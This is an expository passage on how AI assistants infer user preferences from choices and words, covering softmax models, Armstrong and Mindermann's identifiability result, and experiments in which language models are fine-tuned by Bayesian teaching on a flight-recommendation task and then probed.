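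Wojtowicz and colleagues ask a language model why someone might choose each option, condense the answers into 10 or 15 named dimensions, and learn weights only on those. After each choice, the program can also describe what it has inferred and let people correct it. Their corrections shift the centre of the prior on the weights. The researchers tested this in two preregistered experiments, one on moral dilemmas with 450 people and one on films with 449. Learning with the named dimensions improved predictions of choices the model had not seen, and people's corrections improved them further.

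### Preferences or mistakes?

Softmax treats a user's departures from their best option as random, but many are systematic. For example, a traveller might nearly always book whichever flight the website lists first. If a designer adds list position as a feature, the model will learn a large weight on it and predict the bookings well. That weight could mean that the traveller likes flights at the top of lists, or that they don't bother to scroll. An assistant that acts on the first interpretation will book the top flight even when the third one is cheaper and faster. Shuffling the list would show whether position affects the traveller's choices, but not whether the traveller wants it to.

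Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is completely general. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents everything the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. A pair fits the person if *p*(*R*) = π, where π is the person's whole policy, meaning what they would do in every situation. Even an observer who knows π can't rule out any reward function from behaviour alone, because every reward function fits when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π.

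When too many explanations fit, the usual response is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and find absurd pairs among the simplest. One describes a person who wants nothing and follows π anyway, and another describes a person whose only desire, at each moment, is to follow π. Every pair that fits must contain the information in π, and a short program can build either of these pairs from π, so no pair that fits can be much simpler.

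Every sensible pair of planner and reward also has a mirror image, which adds only two minus signs: one reverses the reward and the other reverses the planner's treatment of it. The softmax model has the same mirror image, since β = −4 with weights (0.5, 1) gives exactly the same choice probabilities as β = 4 with weights (−0.5, −1). User B may dislike long flights and usually avoid them, or love long flights and usually choose against that preference. Designers exclude the second reading by requiring β to be positive. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of requirement a normative assumption, meaning a belief about what people are likely to want, or what counts as roughly rational, that we cannot learn by observing behaviour.

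A weaker step in their argument is the conjecture that the sensible account of a person is much more complicated than the absurd ones. They reason that it has to specify every bias in detail, including why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But human behaviour is complicated too, so a very complicated account can still be close to the shortest way of generating it. The mirror image doesn't depend on the conjecture, however, so simplicity alone is not enough to determine what a person wants.

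The main replies accept the result and supplement the evidence from behaviour. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) assumes that people plan nearly optimally, then learns their systematic biases from data. It concludes that this might work, but its evidence comes from simple simulated problems with no real people.

Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, considers giving the program a few labelled examples, such as a case of anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number) marked as a bias. In his optimistic scenario, these labels are enough for the program to understand psychology papers and fiction, from which it learns the rest. In his pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled to separate with a few examples. He notes that anchoring is formally very close to a taste.

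In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. People discount the future more in their actions than in their stated preferences, so a difference between the two can expose a bias. This works only where approval and action have different biases, and someone still has to say which to trust.

Few people would object to most of the assumptions a booking assistant needs, such as that β is positive or that nobody cares about list position for its own sake. The assumptions become contentious when reasonable people disagree about what counts as a mistake. If a traveller pays double to avoid a two-hour layover, a friend might call it a strong preference or a poor decision at the end of a hard week, and the booking record is the same in both cases.

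### What a request reveals

Words are another kind of evidence, and they can separate users whom a choice cannot. Lin and colleagues model a request as doing two jobs, getting the right flight booked now and describing what the speaker generally wants:

$$P(\text{words}\mid\theta)=\alpha\,P_{\text{action}}(\text{words}\mid\theta)+(1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{reward}}(\text{words}\mid\theta)$$

The first term is the probability that a speaker with weights θ would use these words to pick out their best flight from the current list. The second is the probability that the same speaker would use these words to describe θ itself. The number α sets how much the speaker focuses on today's booking rather than on describing θ.

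The traveller who said "I'd like the JetBlue flight" shows what the second term adds. The booking left the odds at 3 to 2 in favour of the short-journey traveller over the JetBlue loyalist. Suppose that either would identify the flight by its airline half the time, but that the loyalist would mention JetBlue in describing their tastes 90% of the time and the short-journey traveller only 10%. With α = 0.5, the words have a likelihood of 0.7 for the loyalist and 0.3 for the other. The odds are now 14 to 9 in favour of the loyalist. (These numbers are invented.)

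To test the model, Lin and colleagues paired up online workers to play a booking game. The "user" received randomly drawn weights and saw three flights in each of six rounds. The "assistant" saw the same flights and had to book the best one for those weights, either by guessing or after asking the user for a description. Both players lost points for wrong bookings and earned more for right ones made without help, so the user had a reason to describe their preferences as well as the current flight. The 813 games produced 2,568 messages.

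The researchers then gave the messages to their program and counted how often its learned weights led to the same choice as the true weights across 1,000 new sets of three flights. Random guessing would score about 33%.

| Evidence | Correct flight on new sets |
|---|---|
| Only the flight that the message refers to | 52.8% |
| Only the description of preferences in the message | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |
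| For comparison: three of the eight weights known exactly | 60.2% |

The wording was more informative than the choice, especially in early rounds, because people mention what they care about most. But they also tend to repeat themselves, while each new flight carries some information about all eight dimensions, so the choices became more useful as the game went on. A fixed α of 0.5 is a crude compromise between the two sources. A program that knew which source to trust in each round would have reached 62.9%, but it is often unclear whether someone who asks for the cheap JetBlue flight likes JetBlue or is only identifying a flight.

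The test was favourable in two ways. It used the 91 games in which the pairs had communicated best, and the users described weights they could read off a screen. People have no such list of their own preferences, and what they say may not match what they choose.

### Corrections, ratings and silence

*QuickLAP* applies the same idea to a person who nudges a robot arm or a steering wheel while explaining why. The nudge shows exactly what the person did but not why. A driver who steers away from a traffic cone also changes the car's distance from a puddle and its position in the lane, so a program that learns only from the steering will adjust the weights on all three.

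The likelihood of a nudge is a relative of softmax. It rises with the improvement in utility that the nudge brings and falls with the size of the nudge, since people avoid effort:

$$P(\text{nudge}\mid\theta)\propto\exp\big(\theta\cdot\Delta\Phi-\lambda\,\lVert\text{change in path}\rVert^2\big)$$

ΔΦ is the resulting change in the features, and λ sets how much people dislike making large corrections. A language model then reads the remark and returns three things for each feature: whether the remark concerns it, how far its weight should move (μ), and how confident the language model is. High confidence becomes a small variance σ². With a normal prior of precision Λ (the inverse of its variance), the most probable new weight is

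$$\theta_i^{\text{new}}=\theta_i+\frac{\sigma_i^2\,\Delta\Phi_i+\mu_i}{\Lambda_i\sigma_i^2+1}$$

If Λ = 1, σ² might be 0.1 after a specific remark such as "Stay away from cones", and the update is then about 0.09 times the nudge plus 0.91 times the language model's suggestion. After a vague "Stay away!", σ² might be 9, which changes the weights to 0.9 for the nudge and 0.1 for the suggestion. The clearer the remark, the more it counts relative to the nudge. The update may count some of the same evidence twice, because the language model receives the nudge as input when it interprets the remark.

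In a simulated road with a cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.59 with nudges alone and 0.08 with nudges and remarks together. Across the simulations, a version that used only the language model's suggestions did about as well as the full method. It did significantly worse when 15 non-experts drove the simulator, because they said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any one feature. The participants preferred the full method and found it easier to understand than learning from nudges alone, though not significantly easier to use. As in the booking game, the researchers had shown them the behaviour they were to teach.

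An edit to an assistant's draft has the same structure as a nudge, because the user prefers the edited version by enough to justify the work of editing. Sentences the user leaves alone may be good, or just not bad enough to be worth fixing.

A rating gives information about how strong a preference is, which a single choice does not. A designer can model a rating as *c* + *s* U(*o*) plus noise, where *c* and *s* describe how the person uses the scale. One user may give a 7 where another would give a 9, so a new user's first rating is hard to interpret, and the differences between that user's ratings are more informative.

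Silence is evidence of satisfaction to the extent that a dissatisfied user would have spoken up. If dissatisfied users complain half the time and satisfied users never do, silence moves even odds to 2 to 1 in favour of satisfaction. If dissatisfied users complain only one time in twenty, silence moves the odds to just 1.05 to 1. *QuickLAP* treats silence about a feature as acceptance. Someone who says "slow down near schools" presumably has no complaint about the lane, so the program puts a tight prior on the lane weight and hardly changes it.

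### Does softmax describe people?

Some evidence suggests that people choose least reliably when options are close in value. *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024) found that people took longest to decide where a probabilistic choice model predicted indifference. Armstrong and Mindermann, reviewing earlier work, report that noisy-rationality models fit several datasets better than older methods, but infer the wrong preferences when people repeat mistakes.

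Softmax treats each mistake as independent. A traveller might care most about price, like user A, but forget to book until the only sensible flights left are fast and expensive. If the program doesn't know about the forgetting and records each booking as a free choice of option 2 over option 1, ten such months move the odds to about 163,000 to 1 in favour of B.

Softmax also handles near-duplicates badly. Suppose a traveller is indifferent between a Delta flight and a JetBlue flight and picks each half the time. If JetBlue adds an otherwise identical flight ten minutes later, softmax gives each of the three a probability of one third, but a real traveller would probably still choose Delta about half the time. An assistant that infers preferences from these choices using softmax will conclude that Delta is better than either JetBlue flight by (ln 2)/β. With ten interchangeable JetBlue flights,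 the false advantage grows to (ln 10)/β.

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the largest dataset here, with 9,831 problems in which people chose between two gambles with known payoffs and probabilities. The share of people choosing a gamble had a correlation of only 0.48 with whether it had the higher expected value. That figure alone doesn't refute softmax, since near-ties would lower it even for a perfect softmax chooser. It is harder to reconcile softmax with people's tendency to gamble on small chances of winning, play safe when the chances are better, and do the opposite with losses. With two options and a positive β, softmax based on expected value always gives the gamble with the higher expected value more than half the probability, so it can't explain a majority choosing the other one. This evidence counts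 only against the combination of softmax and expected value, since a designer could keep softmax and change the utility function so that it weights probabilities as people do.

Liu and colleagues also asked five language models to predict these choices. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated 0.94 with expected value but only 0.61 with people's actual choices. Without step-by-step reasoning, its predictions were noisier and matched neither well. When asked to predict the choices of monkeys, GPT-4o predicted less rational choices, which were closer to the human data.

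A second experiment tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. Participants in an earlier study had ranked 47 choices between sets of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with those of a Bayesian model that inverts the softmax rule, and 0.97 with GPT-4o's. People also assume that others are more rational than they really are. This makes the error hard to catch, because a language model's interpretation of a choice will look reasonable to whoever checks it.

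A user model assumes too much rationality when its β is set too high. Suppose the traveller choosing between the two flights has a β of 4, but the assistant assumes 20. After seeing the traveller choose option 2 once, the assistant will assign B a probability of 0.998, but it will be wrong in 23% of such cases.

Liu and colleagues ran the sweets experiment in April and May 2024, on models that their developers have since replaced, and choices about gambles and sweets differ greatly from everyday requests. Wojtowicz and colleagues, working with a newer model in 2026, report that language models reliably produce reasonable explanations for a choice when asked in words. Judging how much to infer from a single choice is a separate skill. A model could list every sensible reason for booking the fast flight and still be too sure that the traveller had one particular reason.

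## How well language models infer preferences from choices

A language model that works as a personal assistant usually has no explicit θ and no stored posterior. It reads a record of what someone chose and predicts what they would choose next. In theory it could still do this well. *Everything Is Prediction*, a review that treats modern machine learning as Bayesian inference, describes a model's training text as a mixture produced by many hidden "concepts" *z*. Predicting the next word of such text, given all the words so far, then amounts to computing

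$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})=\int p(x_{t+1}\mid z)\,p(z\mid x_{1:t})\,dz$$

The prediction is an average over the possible concepts, weighted by their posterior probabilities given the text. If *z* is a kind of traveller and the text is a list of bookings, this is the same calculation as updating a user model. But according to the review, real language models only partly pass tests of whether they predict this way. For instance, their predictions can change when the same examples appear in a different order.

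To measure how far a model falls short on preferences, researchers need users whose preferences they know exactly.

### The flight task

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026; also published in *Nature Communications*) uses simulated users to test how well language models infer preferences from choices. It adapts the booking game of Lin and colleagues so that the user only picks flights and never describes any preferences.

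Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price, all scaled from 0 to 1. The number of stops has three possible values and the other features have eleven each, so there are 3,993 possible flights. Each user has one weight per feature, on the same five-value scale from −1 to 1 as in the booking game, which gives 624 possible users. Users follow the strict choice rule and break ties at random.

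Each conversation lasts five rounds. In each round, the assistant sees three flights, recommends one, and then learns which one the user wanted. After every round, the researchers test the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights without telling it the answers. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

All 624 users appear equally often, which makes this an unusual population of travellers. Only 250 prefer low fares, while 250 prefer high fares and 124 don't care about price. An assistant therefore can't score well by assuming that everyone wants a short, cheap flight, and has to learn from the choices. Because the population is unusual, the scores don't show how well the assistant would serve ordinary travellers.

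### How the Bayesian Assistant works

Qiu and colleagues compare language models with a program they call the Bayesian Assistant, which starts with a uniform prior over the 624 users. Under the strict rule, after each choice the program rules out every user who would have preferred one of the other two flights, and the remaining users share the probability equally. To recommend a flight, it averages the remaining users' weights and picks the flight with the highest weighted sum using that average. Because utility is linear in the weights, this gives the same recommendation as the expected-utility rule.

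Suppose a smaller version has only two features, price and duration, and two flights per round. There are then 5² − 1 = 24 possible users. At the start, the positive and negative weights cancel out, so the average weight on each feature is zero and the program can only guess.

In the first round, flight A has price 0.1 and duration 0.7, and flight B has price 0.8 and duration 0.3. The traveller picks A, which is cheaper but longer. This choice fits only the 12 of the 24 users for whom 0.4θ_duration is greater than 0.7θ_price.

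In the second round, flight C has price 0.5 and duration 0.1, and flight D price 0.6 and duration 0.9. The program recommends D, although it costs more and takes far longer, because under a uniform prior a traveller who picked a cheap, long flight may well have picked it for its length. The traveller chooses C instead, and the program rules out another seven users.

| | Users left | Average weight on price | Average weight on duration |
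|---|---|---|---|
| Before any choice | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| After the traveller picks A over B | 12 | −0.54 | 0.29 |
| After the traveller picks C over D | 5 | −0.80 | −0.40 |

In the full task, the Bayesian Assistant picks the right flight in 58% of the new sets after one choice and in 81% after five. It can't always identify the user in five rounds, because five choices among three flights have only 3⁵ = 243 possible outcomes and the users have 544 distinct sets of preferences. There are 624 users, but 80 of them have weights exactly half those of another user and so make the same choices. Accuracy also depends on which flights the user chooses from, and it was almost perfect when the researchers selected sets that were highly informative about the user.

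Qiu and colleagues treat the Bayesian Assistant as an upper bound on what any system could achieve. It is a demanding standard but not strictly an upper bound, because it maximises expected utility while the test counts exact matches with the user's choice. As the Delta and JetBlue example showed, the flight with the highest average utility may not be the one that the most probable user would choose. A program that picked the flight that was the favourite of the most remaining users would do at least as well on this test.

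### Language models without training on the task

The researchers tested eight language models that had ordinary training but none on this task. They also asked 720 people to play the assistant, each paired with one simulated user from a subset of 48.

| Assistant | Accuracy after one choice | Accuracy after five choices |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
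| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters. The three smallest models learned almost nothing after the first choice. The largest Llama model gained 13 points, but it needed five choices to reach the accuracy that the Bayesian Assistant had after one.

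Several changes to the procedure made little difference to Gemma 2 9B's accuracy, which was 39% when it was prompted to reason step by step, 36% when the flights appeared as plain numbers, and 37% after 30 rounds instead of five. The extra rounds didn't help because the model wasn't using the evidence it already had.

Part of the problem is that a language model starts with prior assumptions about what travellers prefer. Given no information about a user, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave answers that favoured cheaper, shorter and earlier flights. Gemma's accuracy fell by about ten points for each unit of distance between a user's weights and the model's prior, while the Bayesian Assistant showed no such drop. Gemma reached about 60% when the researchers counted only simulated users whose preferences matched ones that real participants had stated, so its assumptions were reasonable for real people, but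 it applied them to every user.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. The gap between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama is a reason not to assume that newer systems fail in the same ways. Qiu and colleagues leave open how their findings apply to larger models and to those trained to reason in words. The problem may persist, though, as a follow-up to their study cites *BayesBench*, a 2026 benchmark, and one other paper for the claim that pretrained models often fail at reasoning under uncertainty.

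### Why informed guesses teach better than correct answers

Qiu and colleagues then generated ten conversations with each of the 624 users, 6,240 in total. They fine-tuned the three smallest models (trained them further) on these conversations to reproduce the assistant's side. The training took about an hour per model on four H100 processors.

In oracle teaching, the models trained on examples in which the assistant always recommended the flight that the user went on to choose, as if it knew the user's preferences from the start. In Bayesian teaching, the recommendations came from the Bayesian Assistant and were often wrong, especially in the early rounds. The table shows accuracy after five choices, including on two tasks that the models had not trained on.

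| Model | Training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| | Correct answers | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| | Bayesian teaching | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| | Correct answers | 62% | 56% | 63% |
| | Bayesian teaching | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37% | 36% | 43% |
| | Correct answers | 53% | 48% | 66% |
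| | Bayesian teaching | 68% | 59% | 69% |

The Bayesian Assistant makes mistakes but gets better results as a teacher than one that is always right, and the small example above suggests why. After the traveller picks A over B, 12 users remain, of whom seven would choose D next and five would choose C. A model trained on correct answers therefore sees the same history followed by D in seven conversations out of twelve and by C in the other five. Nothing in the history explains the difference, because it depends on preferences that the user hasn't revealed yet. The Bayesian Assistant recommends D every time, based only on what it could know at that point, so a model can learn the rule that connects the history to the recommendation.

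With unlimited examples, a model trained on correct answers could in principle learn the proportions of seven and five that Bayes' rule predicts. *Everything Is Prediction* notes more generally that training a model to predict the next word rewards it for getting such probabilities right. On this view, Bayesian teaching is a shortcut that gives the model the averaged result, so it doesn't have to work it out from many conflicting examples. But Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they used more training examples, so a shortage of examples may not be the full explanation.

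The researchers tested two simpler explanations using Gemma. One was that mistakes of any kind help, perhaps by stopping the model from memorising the examples. They replaced 40% of the correct answers with random wrong ones, roughly matching the Bayesian Assistant's error rate over the five rounds. When trained with these answers, Gemma's accuracy after five choices was only 45%, compared with 61% for training on the correct answers alone, so it matters which mistakes the teacher makes.

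The other explanation was that the Bayesian Assistant had an unfair advantage, because its uniform prior exactly matched the population of simulated users. The researchers replaced that prior with one taken from Gemma's own expectations, and then with one that reversed those expectations. Models trained on these two versions of the Assistant reached 71% and 66%, compared with 76% for the uniform prior. A wrong prior therefore made the trained model worse, but even the model trained with the reversed prior did better than the one trained on correct answers.

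The two sets of examples also differ in whether users correct the assistant, which is harder to rule out as an explanation. An assistant that is always right is never corrected, so a model trained on its conversations has no examples of a user rejecting a recommendation and naming a different flight, which happens all the time in the test. The model trained on conversations with random mistakes did have examples of corrections and still did badly, but it was also trained to give wrong answers. A cleaner test would include mistakes and corrections in the conversations but train the model only on the correct recommendations.

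### More features, hotels and shopping

The training conversations covered all 624 users, so the flight test used new flights but no new kinds of user. The other tests are better evidence of whether the models learned a general skill.

In one experiment, the researchers varied the number of flight features from two to eight, adding arrival time, layover length, cancellation policy and number of bags. The models had been trained on only four features. Adding features makes the task harder for every assistant, including the Bayesian Assistant. The fine-tuned models' performance fell only moderately relative to the Bayesian Assistant's, and Bayesian teaching still worked better than training on correct answers.

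The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, with distance from the centre, price, rating and amenities as its four features. The Bayesian Assistant again reaches 81%, but the models taught on flights reach 59% to 66%, about ten points below their flight scores. Only the names and values of the features changed, so some of what the models learned was specific to flights.

The web shopping task is much less structured than the flight task. The options are real products from 100 categories, each with a title and a description of up to 800 characters. A simulated shopper has a few goals, such as a shirt that is machine washable or a bed with a wood frame, and prefers the product whose text matches them best. There is no Bayesian Assistant for this task because it is hard to list every preference a shopper might have. Models trained directly on shopping conversations served as a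 substitute for an upper bound and reached 81% to 84%. Models given Bayesian teaching on flights alone reached 69% to 73%.

This is the paper's most useful result for developers of assistants, because it suggests that they can train a model on a problem with an exact solution and improve its performance on one without. But the evidence for the Bayesian part of the training is weaker here. Bayesian training beat training on correct answers by 12 points for Gemma, 7 for Llama and 3 for Qwen, and the difference for Qwen was not statistically significant. Untrained Gemma and Llama also improved by eight or nine points between the first and fifth rounds of shopping, so they could already learn from some kinds of choices. Since the shoppers' choices come from matching text, an assistant can probably do fairly well by recommending products that share words with earlier choices, without estimating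 what the shopper cares about.

### What the models say about the user

An assistant can recommend the wrong flight because it inferred the user's preferences incorrectly, or because it inferred them correctly but chose badly. To distinguish these errors, Qiu and colleagues had the simulated user ask questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" They recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer, converted the answers for all four features into weights, and had a separate program use those weights to choose a flight by the Bayesian Assistant's rule.

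Treating the four answers as independent loses information. For instance, the traveller in the small example picked A over B, so they can strongly dislike long flights only if they also strongly dislike high prices. Losing this information affects the next update but not the current recommendation.

| | Accuracy of the model's own choice | Accuracy of a program's choice from its stated beliefs |
|---|---|---|
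| Gemma 2 9B, untrained | 37% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, untrained | 42% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, untrained | 51% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Bayesian teaching | 76% | 72% |
| Llama 3 8B, Bayesian teaching | 75% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Bayesian teaching | 68% | 36% |

The untrained models in the table had inferred more about the user than their recommendations showed. Gemma recommended the flight implied by its stated beliefs less than half the time. After Bayesian teaching, this rate rose to 81% for both Gemma and Llama. Qwen was the exception, because teaching greatly improved its recommendations but not its answers about the user, which remained almost useless.

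The kind of training determines which of the two skills improves. In another experiment, the researchers trained Gemma only on the Bayesian Assistant's best estimate of the user's weights, not on its recommendations. A program using Gemma's stated beliefs chose correctly 79% of the time, but Gemma's own choices were right only 55% of the time. When Gemma was trained on both the estimates and the recommendations, the program was right 79% of the time and Gemma 78%, close to the Bayesian Assistant's 81%.

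### Does a trained model hold beliefs and use them?

Van Steenkiste and Linzen conclude from the transfer to hotels and shopping that language models can "internalize the core principles of Bayesian inference". Good recommendations can't establish this, because very different calculations inside a model could produce them. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, by Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, examines these calculations in the Gemma models from the flight study. It sets four requirements, each harder to meet than the one before.

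| Requirement | What the researchers measured | Bayesian teaching | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model acts like the Bayesian Assistant | Share of recommendations that agree with it | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| The model represents the right beliefs | Distance between its decoded beliefs and the Bayesian Assistant's (0 is identical) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| The model uses those beliefs | Accuracy of its response when researchers edit them (0.5 is no response) | 0.77 | 0.52 |
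| The model turns beliefs into choices correctly | Improvement in agreement when a program chooses from the decoded beliefs | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The first requirement concerns behaviour. The model that had received Bayesian teaching agreed more often with the Bayesian Assistant and made more sensible mistakes. When it was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the Bayesian Assistant's second choice and 17% to its last choice, compared with 48% and 26% for the model trained on correct answers. Changing the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either model, although language models often fail this kind of test. But both models were overconfident. They gave their chosen flight a probability of more than 70% on average, whereas a softmax rule with β = 1, applied to the Bayesian Assistant's expected utilities, gave its favourite flight 46%. The models' probabilities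 were closest to those from the softmax rule when β was about 4.

For the second requirement, Tsvilodub and colleagues trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. The probes recovered beliefs about each flight feature from the middle layers of both fine-tuned models, and did so more accurately after Bayesian teaching. They recovered very little from the original model, so the information came from the fine-tuning.

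A model might carry this information without using it, so the third requirement tests whether editing the information changes the model's recommendations. The researchers averaged the model's internal numbers over the 500 training cases with the strongest belief in one direction, for example that the user wants a long flight. They blended this average into the model's processing of a new conversation and checked the next recommendation. It should change exactly when the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation would change if it were given the same belief. The score of 0.77 averages the accuracy on cases where the recommendation should change and the accuracy on cases where it shouldn't. Blending in random numbers of the same size had almost no effect, so the content of the edit was responsible.

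The model trained on correct answers scored 0.52 (0.54 in the paper's detailed breakdown), close to no response. But the researchers had chosen the layers and the strength of the edit to suit the other model, so part of this difference may come from their settings. Putting the Bayesian-taught model's beliefs into the answer-trained model raised its score to 0.61, and the reverse swap lowered the Bayesian-taught model's score from 0.77 to 0.61. Better beliefs helped but didn't make up the full difference, so the two models must also differ in how they use beliefs.

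To test the fourth requirement, the researchers passed the decoded beliefs to a program that applied the Bayesian Assistant's decision rule. For the Bayesian-taught model, the program's choices agreed with the Bayesian Assistant's 86% of the time, while the model's own choices agreed 84% of the time. The researchers conclude that the model already makes nearly the best choices its beliefs allow, and that the remaining disagreement comes from errors in those beliefs. For the answer-trained model, using the program raised agreement from 69% to 78%, so the model had information about the user that it was not using.

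This conclusion is plausible for Gemma but depends on how accurate the probes are. If the model's beliefs are more accurate than a linear probe can recover, some of the gap comes from how the model makes decisions, and the researchers acknowledge that their decoding may be noisy. The pattern is also weaker in other models. Editing beliefs had a smaller effect on Llama and almost none on Qwen. Even after Bayesian teaching, a program using Qwen's decoded beliefs agreed with the Bayesian Assistant 80% of the time, seven percentage points more than Qwen itself.

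Qwen's internal numbers contain a fairly good estimate of the user's preferences, but its answers to direct questions about them are close to worthless. An assistant asked "What do you think I care about?" may therefore give an answer that has little to do with how it chooses for the user.

In a final experiment on how the Bayesian-taught Gemma combines evidence, Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked parts of the model's access to earlier text in two ways. When it had to update after each choice, as the Bayesian Assistant does, its agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.56. When it could look back at all the earlier choices together while making its final recommendation, agreement fell only to 0.68. The model seems to reread the history each time more than it maintains a running estimate, though the researchers call this analysis exploratory. If this interpretation is right, such a model has no compact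 posterior that a developer could save and load into the next conversation, so it would need the history itself.

### Letting a program do the inference

The alternative is a hybrid, in which a language model translates between ordinary language and a formal description, and a separate program calculates the probabilities. Qiu and colleagues note that such systems are easier to inspect and may be more reliable. Their experiments with Gemma 2 9B also show which parts of the job are worth handing over.

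| Inference about the user | Choice of flight | Accuracy after five choices |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Gemma | 37% |
| Gemma | Program | 48% |
| Program | Gemma | 38% |
| Program | Program | 81% |

In the third row, the researchers gave Gemma the Bayesian Assistant's posterior in words, with a percentage for each level of preference on each feature. This hardly helped, though they caution that there may be better ways to present the information. Still, a developer who pastes a carefully calculated posterior into a prompt could easily gain little from it. With a model like Gemma, the program has to make the choice as well as do the inference.

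The language model then only has to translate, which is trivial for flights because the prompt lists their features. In other domains, translation is most of the work. *QuickLAP* and the method of Wojtowicz and colleagues are both hybrids of this kind. The language model contributes general knowledge about people, and a program keeps track of the evidence.

Under the Bayesian Assistant's strict likelihood, a single error in converting flights into numbers can permanently rule out the user's true preferences. If a language model did the conversion and misread 2% of flights, about 26% of conversations would contain at least one error, since five rounds of three flights involve 15 readings. A softmax likelihood would limit the damage. The strict likelihood already has trouble with real people, who sometimes contradict their own stated preferences, and the Bayesian-taught models did better with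 them than the Bayesian Assistant did.

The more basic limit is that the program can only consider preferences that someone has written down for it. If the list of features for shirts leaves out whether they are machine washable, a shopper who cares only about that will look inconsistent or indifferent, however many shirts they choose. A fine-tuned language model reads the full description and can pick up on such a detail even if nobody listed it. This is Qiu and colleagues' main argument for Bayesian teaching over a hybrid, but they didn't test a hybrid on web shopping, where the comparison would be most informative.

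It may also become less necessary to choose between the two. A language model that can write and run code could build the Bayesian Assistant itself, since the flight task needs only a loop over 624 users and a little arithmetic. It would then make the same inferences as the program in the last row of the table. But it would still have to decide which features to include, which preferences are common and how reliably people choose, all of which the researchers settled in advance for the flight task.

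## How real preferences differ from a recommendation task

The flight task of Qiu and colleagues gives an assistant five advantages that it seldom has in ordinary life. The relevant features already have names, and the user picks from a short list. Each user gives the features fixed weights, always chooses according to those weights, and tells the assistant the correct answer after every round. Inference is harder when any of these conditions is missing. If the weights aren't fixed, it is also doubtful that the user has a definite preference to infer.

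### When people contradict their stated preferences

Qiu and colleagues replaced the simulated users with 500 people to see what happens when choices stop following the weights. Each participant rated their preferences for departure time, duration, stops and price on a five-point scale, then made five choices, each among three flights. The researchers told participants to stay consistent with their ratings and made them think for at least 30 seconds before choosing.

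Even so, participants chose the flight that their ratings predicted only 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. About 40% of participants matched their ratings in at least four of the five rounds. If every choice had the same independent 60% chance of matching, that figure would be about 34%, so some people were probably more consistent than others.

The fine-tuned models and the Bayesian Assistant did much worse with these people than with simulated users. The untrained models did surprisingly well from the start because most participants wanted typical things such as low fares, but these models learned nothing from the participants' choices. The fine-tuned models improved from round to round. Models trained with Bayesian teaching did better than models trained on correct answers in all three model families, but better than untrained models in only some of them. The Bayesian-taught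 models also did better than the exact Bayesian Assistant they had learned to imitate.

A choice can differ from what a person's ratings predict without being a mistake, so the 40% mismatch is not an error rate. For example, someone who strongly prefers both cheap and short flights gets a weight of −1 on price and −1 on duration. Suppose this person chooses between one flight with price 0.2 and duration 0.8 and another with price 0.7 and duration 0.2. The ratings predict the second flight, with a utility of −0.9 against −1.0. But if the person's real weight on duration is −0.8, which the five-point scale can't record, the first flight is better, at −0.84 against −0.86. Interactions between dimensions would also produce mismatches.

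The Bayesian Assistant's strict likelihood does not account for any of this. If each choice has an independent 60% chance of matching the ratings, the preference profile those ratings describe has only an 8% chance (0.6⁵) of remaining possible after all five updates.

In a separate experiment, Qiu and colleagues made simulated users pick a flight other than their favourite in a fixed share of rounds. Every assistant became less accurate as this share rose. The Bayesian Assistant was the most accurate when users always picked their favourite, but when the share was between 10% and 60%, the Bayesian-taught Gemma did better than the Bayesian Assistant and the other versions of Gemma. At 60%, choices reveal very little about a user's preferences, because the user picks their favourite 40% of the time and, if the errors fall evenly, each of the other two flights 30%.

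Qiu and colleagues conclude that a language model can be more robust to noise than the symbolic program it imitates. This is true of their program, but the program had the wrong likelihood for noisy users, and that is easy to change. If users pick a flight other than their best with probability ε (epsilon), a suitable likelihood is

$$P(o\mid\theta)=\begin{cases}1-\varepsilon & \text{if } o \text{ is the best option for } \theta\\ \varepsilon/2 & \text{for each of the other two}\end{cases}$$

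With ε = 0.4, a choice that is best for one possible user and not for another multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 3. Four choices that favour the first user and one that favours the second leave odds of 27 to 1 for the first, whereas the strict rule would have eliminated that user. The experiment compared Gemma only with the strict program, so it doesn't show whether Gemma would beat a program that allowed for errors.

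### What counts as the right answer

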